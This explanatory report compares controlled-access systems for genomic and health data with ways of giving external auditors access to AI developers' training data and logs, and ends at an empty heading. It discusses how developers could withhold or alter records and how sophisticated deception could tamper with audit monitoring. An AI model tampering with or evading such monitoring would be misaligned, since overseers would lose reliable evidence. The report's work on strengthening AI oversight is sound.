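# Biomedical data enclaves as a model for giving outside auditors access to AI training data and logs

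## Background: controlled access in biomedicine and the demand for AI audits

A data enclave is a secure computing environment in which approved outsiders analyse sensitive data that is not supposed to leave. Biomedical researchers, who also call enclaves trusted research environments or secure data environments, use them to study people's genomes and medical histories. A similar environment might serve external auditors of AI companies, who are people or organisations outside a company that check its claims or conduct and report conclusions others can rely on. To do this well, auditors may need to see the data a company trained its models on and records of what the models then did, most of which AI companies keep to themselves.

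### Sharing records without publishing them

Most links between genes and common diseases are weak, and researchers can find them only by comparing the genes and medical histories of many thousands of people. Few teams can collect that much data themselves, so funders press for reuse. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) expects scientists who produce large-scale human genomic data with its money to deposit the data in a designated repository, where other qualified investigators can apply for access. Cohort studies, which follow the same people for years, share data for similar reasons. UK Biobank, the best-known British one, has genomic and health data from over 500,000 participants, according to BioNews in *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*.

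Genomic data is hard to publish safely, though publishing everything would be simpler than controlling access. A data holder (whoever has physical and legal control of the data) can remove names and addresses, but the de-identified records may still be traceable to a person. DIGIT, a technology news outlet, describes some genomic data as "nearly impossible to anonymise" and warns of discrimination in insurance and law enforcement. The ICO, the UK's privacy regulator, is more guarded in *Regulatory issues*. It says genomic information does not always count as personal, since roughly 98% of a genome is non-coding DNA that may be hard to link to a known person in isolation, though better analytical tools could change this. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, because a file published online cannot be recalled if someone later finds a new way to analyse it.

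Controlled access is the usual compromise. The data holder admits only approved people, for an approved purpose, under a signed agreement.

### From request to result

*How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* lists the steps for getting data from NIH's Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP). The applicant must be a permanent employee of a research institution, at about the level of a professor or senior researcher. Graduate students and postdocs may work on the project but cannot apply. The request goes first to a signing official at the applicant's own institution, who reviews and co-signs it, and then to a data access committee, which decides whether to grant it. The committee compares the proposed research with the dataset's limits on use. It can ask for more information if the purpose is unclear, or if the work might harm a group of people, for instance by stigmatising them.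 Some requests are rejected because they conflict with the limits on use, and others because of clerical errors, such as applicants naming themselves as their own signing official.

Approval lasts one year and can be renewed. NIH's Data Use Certification names the parties to the agreement as the investigator, the investigator's institution and NIH. Once approved, the investigator may download the data. dbGaP can therefore provide controlled access without an enclave, but NIH then depends on the institution to protect its copy.

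An enclave changes what happens after approval. Genomics England, a company owned by the UK government, keeps its participants' data in what its *Privacy notice* calls "a reading library not a lending library". *Join the Research Network* sets out the familiar steps for getting access. An academic applies, their institution confirms the affiliation, and Genomics England reviews the application. The academic then proposes a project and takes training in information governance before entering the environment. Drug and biotechnology firms face an ethical review by an Access Review Committee and must sign a data access agreement. According to training slides from Genomics England, researchers inside the environment can work with the data, paste text in, bring their own packaged software and visit a short list of approved websites. They cannot paste anything out, share folders with their own computers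 or reach most of the internet.

Results leave through an output check, a review of every file before it goes out. Genomics England calls the checkpoint the Airlock, and Sato and O'Donovan, in *Airlock*, describe how it works:

1. The researcher fills in a form that names the files and the project.
2. Staff confirm that the project is active, that the request fits its scope and that the researcher registered it at least a month earlier.
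3. Staff then look through the files for identifiers and other risky content. They sort data types into five tiers, from participant IDs and raw sequences (tier 1, which they will generally refuse to release) down to scripts and methods notes (tier 5). Researchers should mask any count below five, since a table that shows two people with a rare condition in one group may give them away.
4. Hard cases go to a committee of Genomics England staff, whose past decisions serve as a kind of case law.

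Researchers have published more than 400 peer-reviewed papers using biomedical data enclaves. The data holder's own employees decide which results a researcher may take out of the enclave, and this causes little trouble when the finding concerns a gene variant.

### The Five Safes

Much of this practice shares a vocabulary, the Five Safes. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, trace it to the start of 2003, when the board of the UK Office for National Statistics considered a proposal to let academics analyse sensitive records in a virtual research centre. The proposal had four headings: safe projects, people, settings and outputs. The office had added safe data by 2008, and a researcher from New Zealand suggested the present name in the early 2010s. The table adapts Green and Ritchie's comparison of two ways to release the same dataset.

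| Dimension | Question | Licensed download | Secure facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | Online application | Application with human review |
| Safe people | How far can the data holder trust the users? | Licence | Compulsory training |
| Safe settings | How much protection does the working environment give? | Online guidance | Isolated environment |
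| Safe outputs | Could the results expose someone? | No control | Manual review of every output |
| Safe data | Is the level of detail appropriate? | Reduced detail, such as little geography | De-identification only |

The right-hand columns show why enclaves are attractive. If a data holder puts a dataset on the open web, the only way to protect it is to degrade the data. If the holder controls the projects, people, settings and outputs, the data can stay nearly intact, and researchers get much more out of it. Green and Ritchie stress that the five dimensions are scales that a data holder can adjust, and that an arrangement can be weak on one and still be acceptable overall. They also concede that the framework guarantees nothing, and they consider it meaningless for one UK government organisation to declare itself "Five Safes compliant". They restrict their paper to public-sector research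 because, they argue, operational uses, in which they include AI modelling, raise different challenges.

The framework has recently gained official backing in genomics. The UK government's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), published on 2 July, covers how government-funded holders of such data should decide on requests, how users should access the data, and what to consider when an application comes from abroad. The Health Research Authority, which coordinates research governance in the UK, summarises the approach in *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) as secure data environments, controls on international access and security measures based on the Five Safes. In April, before the guidance came out, de-identified UK Biobank records had appeared for sale on Chinese e-commerce sites. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data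 Infrastructures*, take that breach as evidence that review before access is not enough and that data holders must keep monitoring what users do afterwards.

### What AI developers hold

Training data means all the material an AI developer uses to build a model: scraped and licensed text, feedback from human raters, and the tasks and transcripts from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives scores. Public descriptions of this material give little detail. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes a "proprietary mix" of public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. A separate public summary from Anthropic (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5, adds that the company's crawlers gathered text and images between March 2024 and July 2026 from "most forms of publicly available online data". The AI Accountability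 Lab (AIAL) in Dublin graded that summary in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), giving the document as a whole 85 for transparency, but 35 for the section on private data sources and 45 for the section on user data. An auditor would probably most want help with those two kinds of data, since outsiders can at least sample the public web.

Logs are records of what a model did. Deployment logs come from real users and can contain whatever people type into a chatbot, including medical worries, business plans and private information about other people. Internal logs come from the developer's tests and its staff's use of the model, and they may be the only record of a model misbehaving before release.

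Training data and logs are both enormous. Meta disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A person reading day and night would need about 80,000 years to read that much. OpenAI said in July 2025 that users were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. These figures are old, and the largest current ones are presumably much higher. No auditor can read all of this material, so auditors have to search it, sample it and run programs over it, which is already a reason to work where the data is stored.

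AI developers have mostly legitimate reasons for secrecy. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) mention privacy law, trade secrets and export controls, which may restrict what foreign nationals can see. Deep access could also expose a company to theft or sabotage, and at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen. Developers may also worry that an auditor who works for several of them will pass information between them. But developers can give the same reasons for withholding anything they would rather hide, such as pirated books or the log of a test that went badly.

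### The proposal for frontier AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most complete proposal so far for outside scrutiny of AI developers. Miles Brundage, of the auditing institute AVERI, wrote it with nearly fifty co-authors from universities, testing organisations and think tanks, not all of whom endorse every claim. They propose that independent experts verify the safety and security claims of the most advanced developers, and compare these companies' practices with their own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

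They insist that audits cover the whole company. A developer runs many models at once, including internal ones with broader permissions than the public product, so an audit can assess the flagship model correctly and still miss a dangerous one. They also say that findings should lapse when the systems change, and that auditors should disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move between industry and auditing. A separate body, modeled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States, would audit the AI auditors.

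How much to trust an audit depends on what the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each adding to the access auditors get at the level below.

| Level | Duration | Access, with training data and logs in particular | What could still escape the auditor | Cost and readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; some internal information; the company's word about training | Any intentional concealment; undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000; possible now |
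| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial view of model internals; samples of training and testing logs; subsets of training data; computing records; staff interviews | Long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; problems outside the sample | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; training data; detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin; authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
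| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The two higher levels depend partly on technology that did not yet exist when they wrote, and their dates assumed prompt and significant investment.

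Auditors first get access to training data and logs at AAL-2, but only to part of them. An enclave seems to fit best at this level, because a developer could load a sample into an isolated environment and let the auditor work on it. But an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the sample is representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. Removing these assumptions requires solving what Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem, which is to confirm that nothing material to the question is missing from the data the auditor sees.

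Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. By then, the evaluation group METR had already investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents.

### The analogy and its difficulty

Supporters of the biomedical model have a good case. Like AI developers, biobanks and genomic repositories held data that was valuable, risky to release and useful to outsiders, and they found that outsiders could analyse it without possessing it. The Five Safes apply to AI audits with little change. The safe project is the scope of the audit, the safe person is an accredited auditor, and the safe setting is a locked-down machine near the developer's own. The safe data are logs with users' names removed, and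 the safe output is a report checked to keep trade secrets out.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) already proposes a version of this for AI. Scientists who train biological models on the most hazardous virus data would do so inside trusted research environments, bringing their code to the data and taking out only outputs that have passed a risk check. The paper cites OpenSAFELY in England, the SAIL Databank's platform and a US enclave for COVID-19 records as evidence that the method scales, but acknowledges that none of these shows it working for large AI training runs. The proposal does not cover audits. It deals with scientists who might misuse the data and a data holder trying to prevent that.

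Biomedical enclaves share that assumption. The application, the committee, the training, the isolated machine and the Airlock all protect the data from its user. Hardly anyone asks whether the biobank has left out some of the records, because it usually has nothing to gain by doing so. An AI developer under audit may gain a great deal from leaving out records. If it runs the enclave on the usual terms, it chooses which logs to load, can watch what the auditor searches for, and reads the findings before they leave. Brundage and colleagues recognize part of this danger and call for environments that also prevent the company from observing or influencing the auditor's tests. Nobody has settled how far an enclave designed to guard against untrustworthy users can also protect an auditor from a data holder with something to hide.

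## Custody: who holds the data while outsiders examine it

Whoever runs the machine that stores a dataset can change the data, watch the people who study it there and end their access. The arrangement that best protects the data may therefore work poorly for an audit.

### Four arrangements in biomedicine

The simplest arrangement is to send the researcher a copy. The NIH database dbGaP supplies encrypted files, which the researcher decrypts on their institution's computers. From then on, the institution decides who can open or copy them and holds any record of who did what.

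NIH learns little about what happens to data after it shares them. GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, counts 21 restricted repositories of individual genomic data that NIH maintains or supports, most of which allow downloads. The repositories received about 47,200 requests in fiscal year 2023. NIH told GAO of 40 confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024. Ten were only missing citations, but seven were security breaches, such as compromised servers, and in three cases unapproved people had used the data. NIH learned of the violations from researchers' renewal and close-out paperwork, researchers' own reports and whistleblowers. Its officials said they check an institution's encryption and physical security only when they already suspect an incident. With so little checking, NIH would have recorded few violations even if there had been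 many, so the small count relative to tens of thousands of requests a year doesn't show that violations are rare.

All of Us, an NIH programme that aims to enrol at least a million people in the United States, keeps its data in an enclave instead. Researchers analyse the data on the programme's cloud platform, the Researcher Workbench, and may not download it. They cannot use their own copy of SAS, a common statistics package, according to the All of Us Research Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The programme audits users at random, and the platform alerts staff when someone moves a large amount of data. Genomics England has much the same control over its enclave. It stores the data, decides what anyone may copy out and can record what users do.

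These rules depend on software to enforce them. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) audited the organisation that runs the All of Us data centre for NIH. HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity* found that NIH had not ensured the centre limited users' access as the programme's policies required. The trade publication Digital Health Insights reports that the auditors could start a forbidden download of participants' records by ticking a box to confirm that they understood the policy. The centre's systems could not tell such records from harmless results, so it relied on warnings and on monitoring afterwards. The inspector general recommended a control to prevent these downloads, and in April 2026 closed the recommendation as implemented.

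The National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C) gave custody to a body that had not collected the data. Hospitals and clinics across the United States kept their original patient records and sent copies to a central enclave run by an NIH centre. Researchers worked on the pooled records inside the enclave, while the centre controlled what left and kept the record of users' activity. The hospitals used several record formats, so the project had to convert the records to a single format before researchers could compare patients.

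OpenSAFELY leaves English family doctors' records in the data centres of the companies that supply the doctors' software. Researchers write their code using dummy data, send it to run on the real records and receive only checked results, so they never have a patient's record to copy. OpenSAFELY also publishes a log of the jobs that researchers run. Bloomfield and colleagues note that some research environments do this.

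### NIH's security rules and what they cost

NIH still allows downloads, but since 2024 it has made them much harder to host. NIH's rules for users hold researchers and their institutions "ultimately responsible" for the data they receive (NIH, 2024). They must attest that the institution complies with NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified federal information on outside computers. The version most institutions cite has 110 controls, including rules on who can log in and how staff respond to an incident. The requirement took effect on 25 January 2025, according to a notice from Washington University in St. Louis, *Implementation Update for Data Management and Access Practices* (WashU, 2024). It covers renewals as well as new requests, and because approvals last a year, it would have reached almost every active project by early 2026.

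In April 2025 NIH barred institutions in China, Russia and four other countries from its controlled-access data. NOT-OD-25-159, a notice NIH (2025) issued in September, sets common standards for how its repositories accept data, handle requests and secure their systems. The last requirements are due by 25 February 2026, and a repository that cannot comply may move its data to one that can. The draft Controlled-Access Data Policy, which NIH (2025) published in December, would go further by requiring NIH-funded researchers to protect eleven types of human data, from genomes to precise locations and scans of the face, unless participants explicitly agree to open sharing or the law provides for it. A repository that only asks its users to register would not count as controlled access.

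In *Strengthening Trust and Leadership*, NIH's chief information officer, Falvella (2026), explains that until recently most research institutions did not have to follow specific security standards, which made them easier targets than hospitals or government agencies.

The user rule is looser in practice than its 110 controls might suggest. NIH accepts a written security plan with dates for meeting any missing controls, according to *NIST SP 800-171* (2025) from the Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation, which represents university computing centres. The Defense Department, which uses the same standard for its contractors, planned to start requiring outside audits in 2026. NIH still relies on institutions to vouch for their own compliance, although it now asks for much more detail.

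Compliance is expensive, and estimates differ widely because they measure different things. CASC cites a survey in which universities with small research budgets spent about $20,000 on computing, preparation and training, and larger ones about $213,000, excluding new high-performance hardware and software. NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* contains higher estimates. Susan Tapert, a psychiatry professor at the University of California San Diego, reports a quote of about $100,000 to set up a compliant enclave and $80,000 a year to run it, with a typical wait of 8 to 12 months. An association of public universities cites one member that expects to spend $2–5 million to bring a single repository up to the standard and another that expects upkeep to cost $30,000 per user per year. The people who submitted these figures wanted lighter rules, so the figures probably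 lean high.

Some institutions were not ready in time. On 21 October 2025, Wake Forest CTSI told researchers that they had temporarily lost access to dbGaP and other controlled-access repositories (*Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance*). More than 25 internal teams were working through the 110 controls with help from outside contractors. Wake Forest hoped to finish in January 2026 and committed to finishing by the end of March, so researchers faced months without the data.

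Washington University's *NIST SP 800-171 Compliance for Controlled-Access Data Security* (2025) requires labs that keep NIH data on their own servers to move it to a central facility, or another certified one, when they renew their agreements. Departments with large clusters can keep them only if they pay for compliance, including an outside review every three years. The university's accounts with Amazon, Microsoft and Google did not qualify.

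Several commenters, including Tapert, asked NIH to provide a shared secure environment because it makes little sense for every campus to build its own. The same reasoning would apply to AI auditors. At $30,000 per user, a ten-person audit team that kept its own copy of a developer's data would pay $300,000 a year for security. That equals the low end of what Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire audit at their lowest level. An audit firm with several clients could spread that cost across them, but a small non-profit might struggle to pay it.

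### Counterparts for AI audits

A downloaded copy would give an AI auditor the most independence. NIH cannot see what researchers do with their copies, which is a concern if the data might leak. The same lack of oversight would help an audit, because the developer could not see what the auditor searched for, change a file halfway through or shut off the machine. But few developers will hand over millions of private conversations, and privacy law may forbid it, so the realistic options leave more control with someone other than the auditor.

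| Where the auditor works | Closest biomedical model | Who could alter the data | Who could watch the auditor | Who could end access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's own computers | dbGaP download | Developer, before sending it | Nobody outside the audit team's organisation | Developer could demand deletion but would have to trust or sue |
| Developer-issued laptop | Enclave run by the data holder, used remotely | Developer, at any time | Developer | Developer, at once |
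| Developer's premises | Enclave run by the data holder | Developer, at any time | Developer | Developer, at once |
| Clean room | Depends on who runs it | Whoever fills or runs the room | Whoever runs the room | Whoever runs the room |
| Neutral host | N3C | Developer before deposit, host afterwards | Host | Host, and the developer if the contract allows |
| Trusted hardware at the developer | OpenSAFELY, with stronger secrecy | Developer, before loading it | Nobody, if the hardware works | Developer, by switching it off |

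Brundage and colleagues suggest both working on the developer's premises and using devices that the developer issues, secures and monitors. The developer controls such a laptop and can log every keystroke even when it sits on the auditor's own desk, so using one is not equivalent to a dbGaP download. Working on site at least puts the auditor near the engineers, who can explain how the systems fit together. To stop a developer from ending an audit that goes badly, Brundage and colleagues want written terms for when it may restrict or revoke access, and independent mediation quick enough that a dispute does not stall the work. A contract can protect against loss of access reasonably well, because everybody notices when it happens, but a promise not to look at the auditor's searches is much harder to enforce.

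Clean rooms and clean teams come from mergers. A company considering buying a competitor needs to see its prices and customer contracts to judge what the business is worth, but competition law limits what rivals may tell each other before the deal closes. The seller therefore puts the sensitive documents in a clean room, an isolated physical or digital space that only a clean team may enter. The team's members, often outside advisers, take no part in decisions that the information could distort, such as setting the buyer's own prices. They read the documents and summarize them for the buyer's managers.

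An AI clean team would make it harder for an auditor to carry secrets from one developer to the next. The few people who read a developer's training data could agree not to audit its rivals for a period, and their colleagues would receive only the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also mention dividing an audit so that different auditors see different parts of the company. That protects secrets but makes some problems harder to find. If one team reads the training data and another reads the incident logs, neither may notice that strange behaviour in the logs began with a particular batch of training tasks.

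A clean room does not settle who has custody. In a merger, the seller usually supplies the data in the room and could leave things out. A buyer who suspects this can abandon the deal, or can insist on warranties and sue later if they prove false. An AI auditor can refuse to endorse a developer's claims, but the refusal will matter to the developer only if a regulator, insurer or large customer insists on an endorsement.

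The OpenSAFELY model has a flaw for audits, because the developer would run the auditor's code and could read it first to learn the auditor's questions. Publishing every job would make this worse unless the log stayed sealed until the audit ended, when it would become useful evidence of what the auditor had asked. A trusted execution environment is hardware that isolates a computation even from the machine's owner and can prove which program ran. It might hide the auditor's questions while letting the data stay with the developer.

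The technology is at an early stage. The non-profit OpenMined has tested it with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but as of January 2026 only on small, non-production systems, according to Brundage and colleagues. Bloomfield and colleagues think it may be very difficult or impossible to keep sensitive data hidden throughout a research project. Even perfect hardware would show only that the right program ran on whatever data the developer had loaded.

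### A neutral custodian

Of these options, only a neutral host gives custody of the stored data to neither the developer nor the auditor. The developer would deposit its data with an organisation that neither built the model nor conducts the audit. It could then no longer secretly edit a log after learning what the auditor was looking for. The host could keep the record of the auditor's searches that security requires without showing it to the developer. A second auditor could later repeat the analysis on the same data, which is difficult when the only copy is in a live system that changes daily.

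N3C shows that a central body can hold sensitive records from many sources while outsiders examine them, but it had easier conditions. The hospitals joined by choice during a pandemic and had little reason to alter what they sent. The US government paid for the enclave. If AI developers paid for an enclave and could switch hosts, the host would have some reason to please them. A custodian also can't protect data that a developer removed before the deposit.

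The risk of theft is the most serious objection. A host with records from several developers would be a more attractive target than any one of them, and a new non-profit is unlikely to match the security of a large technology company. It might also not know what it needs to protect. The HHS inspector general found that NIH had never told the organisation running the All of Us data centre about the national security concerns around genomic data, so the organisation could not choose security controls that addressed them. NIH agreed to fix this, and the inspector general closed the recommendation in April 2026. An AI host would likewise depend on developers to tell it which files a foreign intelligence service would most want, and a developer might be unwilling to do so.

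Text data is easier to move than its size suggests. At about four bytes a token, the 15 trillion tokens behind Llama 3 would fill roughly 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection could carry in about 13 hours. If each of the 2.5 billion daily prompts to ChatGPT in July 2025 took up 4 kilobytes together with its answer, the logs would grow by 10 terabytes a day, and a full year of them would take about a month to send over the same connection. Images, video and the long transcripts of AI agents at work would add a great deal, but an auditor who needs only a 1% sample could still move it manageably.

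Analysing the data after the move may cost more than moving it. An auditor might want to run a model over billions of conversations, and CASC cites studies that put large-scale computing in the cloud at three to eight times the cost of doing it on site. CASC also told NIH that the security standard NIST SP 800-171 is designed for ordinary office systems and is hard for large computing clusters to meet in full. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that enclaves for large training runs may need special clusters or a partnership with one of the biggest cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three biggest, all develop AI and have invested in other developers. A neutral host could therefore end up renting machines from a company under audit or one of its shareholders.

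Moving the data also separates it from the people who understand it. An engineer at the developer may know that a field in the logs changed its meaning in March, or that a two-day gap was caused by an outage and not a deletion. The host's staff would have to learn this or ask, and their questions could reveal what the auditor had found. N3C had to reconcile formats from many hospitals, but many people in medicine already knew those formats, while a developer's internal logs may make sense only to the team that designed them. The host could require written documentation with every deposit, but it would not cover everything, and engineers often don't keep documentation up to date.

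Given these drawbacks, it probably makes sense to divide custody. The developer could keep most of the training data and logs, and deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each file with the host as soon as it created the file. A fingerprint is a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the file, and it would be almost useless to a thief. The host would take full copies only of the samples an auditor chose and the logs from serious incidents, which are small enough to move and which a developer would be most tempted to change.

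## Vetting: who decides which outsiders get in

Someone must decide which outsiders may use the data, regardless of who holds it. In biomedicine, a data access committee usually decides, and an applicant's findings are unlikely to harm it. AI developers usually make this decision themselves, even though an auditor's findings could seriously harm them.

### A dbGaP request, step by step

The limits on how a dataset can be used are set before any researcher requests it. Suppose 5,000 people join a study of heart disease. Some consent to any research on their data, and others only to research on heart disease. When the university behind the study submits the data to dbGaP, it certifies which uses the consent forms allow and exclude. dbGaP then sorts the participants into consent groups, which never overlap, according to the *GaP FAQ Archive* (2009) from NCBI, the NIH centre that runs the database.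 A researcher who wants the whole study must therefore request the data for every group and respect the limits on each.

Suppose a cardiologist at another university wants to look for genes linked to early heart failure. The cardiologist writes a research use statement of at most 2,000 characters (roughly 300 words). It gives the aims, study design and analysis plan, and explains how the project fits the limits on the data. NIH publishes the statements of approved projects, along with the investigators' names and a summary for lay readers. NIH (2026) estimates that each request takes an investigator 45 minutes.

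The university's signing official, who can legally bind the university, then signs the application, assuring NIH that the university has followed the law and its own policies, obtained ethics approval if the dataset requires it, and consulted the departments concerned. The application also includes the attestation on NIST SP 800-171. NIH expects the official to spend half an hour on each request, which leaves little time to investigate.

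The request next goes to the committee responsible for the dataset. A committee may serve one NIH institute or several. NIH's *Data Access Request (DAR) Approvals and Disapprovals by Data Access Committee (DAC)* describes a committee that handles addiction, ageing and mental health together. According to HHS Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities Exist for the National Institutes of Health to Strengthen Controls* (2019), institute directors appoint the members, who are NIH employees with expertise in fields such as science and bioethics.

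The committee mainly checks whether the proposed use fits the limits on the data. Heart failure is a heart disease, so the cardiologist may use records from both consent groups. A project on alcoholism could use only the records of people who agreed to all kinds of research. If the committee rejects a request, it gives a reason, and NIH lets the applicant correct the problem and try again.

The agreement covers only the project described in the request. The cardiologist needs an amendment to add a dataset and a new request to pursue a new question. A collaborator at another university must apply separately, using the same title and research statement. If the cardiologist changes jobs, the project closes, and the new employer has to support a new application. NIH can end the agreement at any time "for any reason at its discretion".

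Before the year is up, the investigator reports on publications, future plans and any violations. They then either renew the project or close it and destroy the data, except for encrypted copies needed to support published results. NIH allows 15 minutes for this form. The committee relies on the researcher's own account both before and after approval, and some researchers break the rules. The 40 violations that NIH reported to GAO included seven cases of research outside the approved project and three of research that broke limits on reuse, such as for-profit work.

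### Standard terms and portable credentials

Consent forms rarely use the same words, so committees have to work out what each one allows. The Data Use Ontology (DUO) replaces the wording with codes that software can read. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), a non-profit that sets technical standards, approved it in 2019. DUO had 25 terms of two types when Lawson, Cabili and colleagues described it in *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (2021). Permissions state the main kind of use allowed, such as general research, health research or research on one disease. Modifiers add conditions, such as non-commercial use only.

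The researcher describes the project with the same codes, and software compares the two sets. The codes form a hierarchy, so the software can infer that a melanoma study counts as health research and may use a dataset open to all health research. It will also rule out an ancestry study's use of a dataset restricted to melanoma.

More than 200,000 datasets had DUO codes by 2021, but a single Japanese network accounted for 203,900 of them because it counts every sample as a dataset. The other organisations on the list had about 2,500 between them, so the standard had spread less widely than the total implies.

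*Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of DUOS, software that uses the codes to suggest decisions. It agreed with human committees on all 51 requests. This is a good result, but the sample is small. Software that disagreed with committees 5% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of matching them on all 51 requests. Committee members interviewed for *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* unanimously rejected full automation, and some doubted that software could judge the social and ethical context of a project.

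GA4GH has a second standard, the Passport, for information about the researcher. It saves each data holder from checking the same person from scratch. Voisin, Linden and colleagues (2021), in *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions*, describe it as a digital identity made up of signed statements called visas. There are five types:

- permission from a committee to use particular datasets;
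- confirmation that the person is a genuine researcher or clinician;
- the person's employer and role;
- terms and policies that the person has accepted;
- proof that several accounts belong to the same person.

The computing environment checks the signatures and admits the user if the visas meet its rules. Visas expire, and an issuer can revoke one early, for example when a researcher changes employer.

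Passports would suit AI auditors well. An accreditation body could issue a visa confirming an auditor's qualifications, and the auditor's firm could issue another confirming that they still work there. Every developer's enclave could then rely on the same checks. DUO would help less, because a developer that chose the codes for its own data could exclude audits from the permitted uses.

### How well committees work

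Committees approve most requests. NIH committees approved around 78% in fiscal year 2023, according to GAO. For data from two large American cancer screening trials, *Data sharing in clinical trials* reports approval rates of 93% (199 of 215 requests) and 89% (214 of 240) between 2012 and 2016. The main reason for rejection was that the data could not answer the applicant's question. Applicants can read the limits on a dataset and avoid requests that would fail, so high approval rates do not prove that committees are lax.

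Delays are a bigger complaint, although the committee causes only some of them. In 2017, NCBI put the average committee review at two weeks. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* reports a median of 28 days and a mean of 40 for the studies' committees at a British dementia research platform, so a few requests must have taken much longer than the rest. The platform treats a project as closed if the committee has not replied within 200 days.

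Researchers usually wait much longer than this for the data itself. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* covers 80 people who had used dbGaP. Thirty of them said their first application took less than three months from start to finish, and another 30 said three to four months. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data*, which draws on experience at the University of California, Santa Cruz, reports two to three months for a simple case and up to six for a complicated one. Part of that time goes to review by university lawyers and other internal reviewers. One request to a Canadian partner needed approval from Canada's Finance Ministry.

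A three-month wait would be awkward for a scientist but might ruin an AI audit. It could last longer than an entire AAL-1 audit, and the developer might replace the model before the auditor saw any data.

*Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of 35 committee members around the world. About 42% said their committee decided within a week or so, and 27% said it took at least four weeks. Members most often explained delays by saying that applicants had left out information (71%). Committee work was not in the job description of 71% of members, so many presumably fit it around other duties. The researchers recruited partly from a working group they lead, whose members may take more interest in good procedure than most committee members do.

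The survey also found that 41% of the committees required unanimity, 41% decided by majority vote and 15% left the decision to the chair. At 11% of committees, a single member handled requests. When asked about delays, 29% of members mentioned disagreements within the committee over what the terms of use allowed.

Committees can also disagree with each other. According to the 2021 paper by Lawson and colleagues, some read a ban on "commercial use" as excluding companies, while others read it as excluding any work with a commercial purpose, whoever does it. One committee might therefore turn away a drug company that wanted to do basic research, and another might let it in. NIH has tried to reduce such differences between its own repositories by requiring them to adopt standard access processes by 1 November 2025.

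Conflicts of interest are harder to measure. Committees, rather than individual researchers, usually decide who gets genomic data, as Shabani, Knoppers and Borry (2015) note in *From the principles of genomic data sharing to the practices*. This prevents a scientist from refusing to share with a rival, but it does not remove every conflict. *Access Governance for Biobanks* describes LifeLines, a biobank whose own board of senior scientists reviews proposals. A board member could delay a competitor's project or pick up ideas from it. An outsider would struggle to spot favouritism because some biobanks do not publish their committee members' names and, as Rahimzadeh and colleagues point out, most committees do not publish their decisions.

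### The bar on countries of concern

For years NIH judged foreign and domestic applicants by the same criteria. In 2019 the HHS Office of Inspector General criticised NIH for ignoring national security. NIH had given genomic data to companies including WuXi Nextcode Genomics and Shenzhen BGI Technology, which the FBI had linked to the Chinese government. The inspector general recommended a risk assessment and extra controls for foreign researchers, and NIH disagreed.

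By fiscal year 2023, about 7% of requests, or roughly 3,300, came from what the US government calls countries of concern, according to GAO. Nearly all were from China, and committees approved them at about the same rate as other requests. In April 2024 NIH told its committees to reject new requests from these countries, though it continued to renew existing projects. A few applications had raised doubts about who the applicants were, and NIH said it did not have the staff to examine thousands of such requests a year.

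NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) went further and barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from NIH's controlled-access repositories and the associated data, starting on 4 April 2025. It made no exception for existing projects.

It is difficult to say how much risk the bar removes. None of the 40 confirmed violations involved a country of concern, but a researcher working for a foreign intelligence service would probably not have reported one. The bar is also based on an institution's location, so it would not stop an agent at an American university. The harm is easier to see, since scientists in these countries lose access whether or not they have done anything wrong.

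AI audits will need some restrictions of this kind, since a developer's training data and logs could help a rival state. One advantage of a blanket rule is that everyone can read it in advance. If each developer could instead reject individual auditors on security grounds, it could use the same power to exclude auditors it found too critical.

### How AI developers choose their auditors

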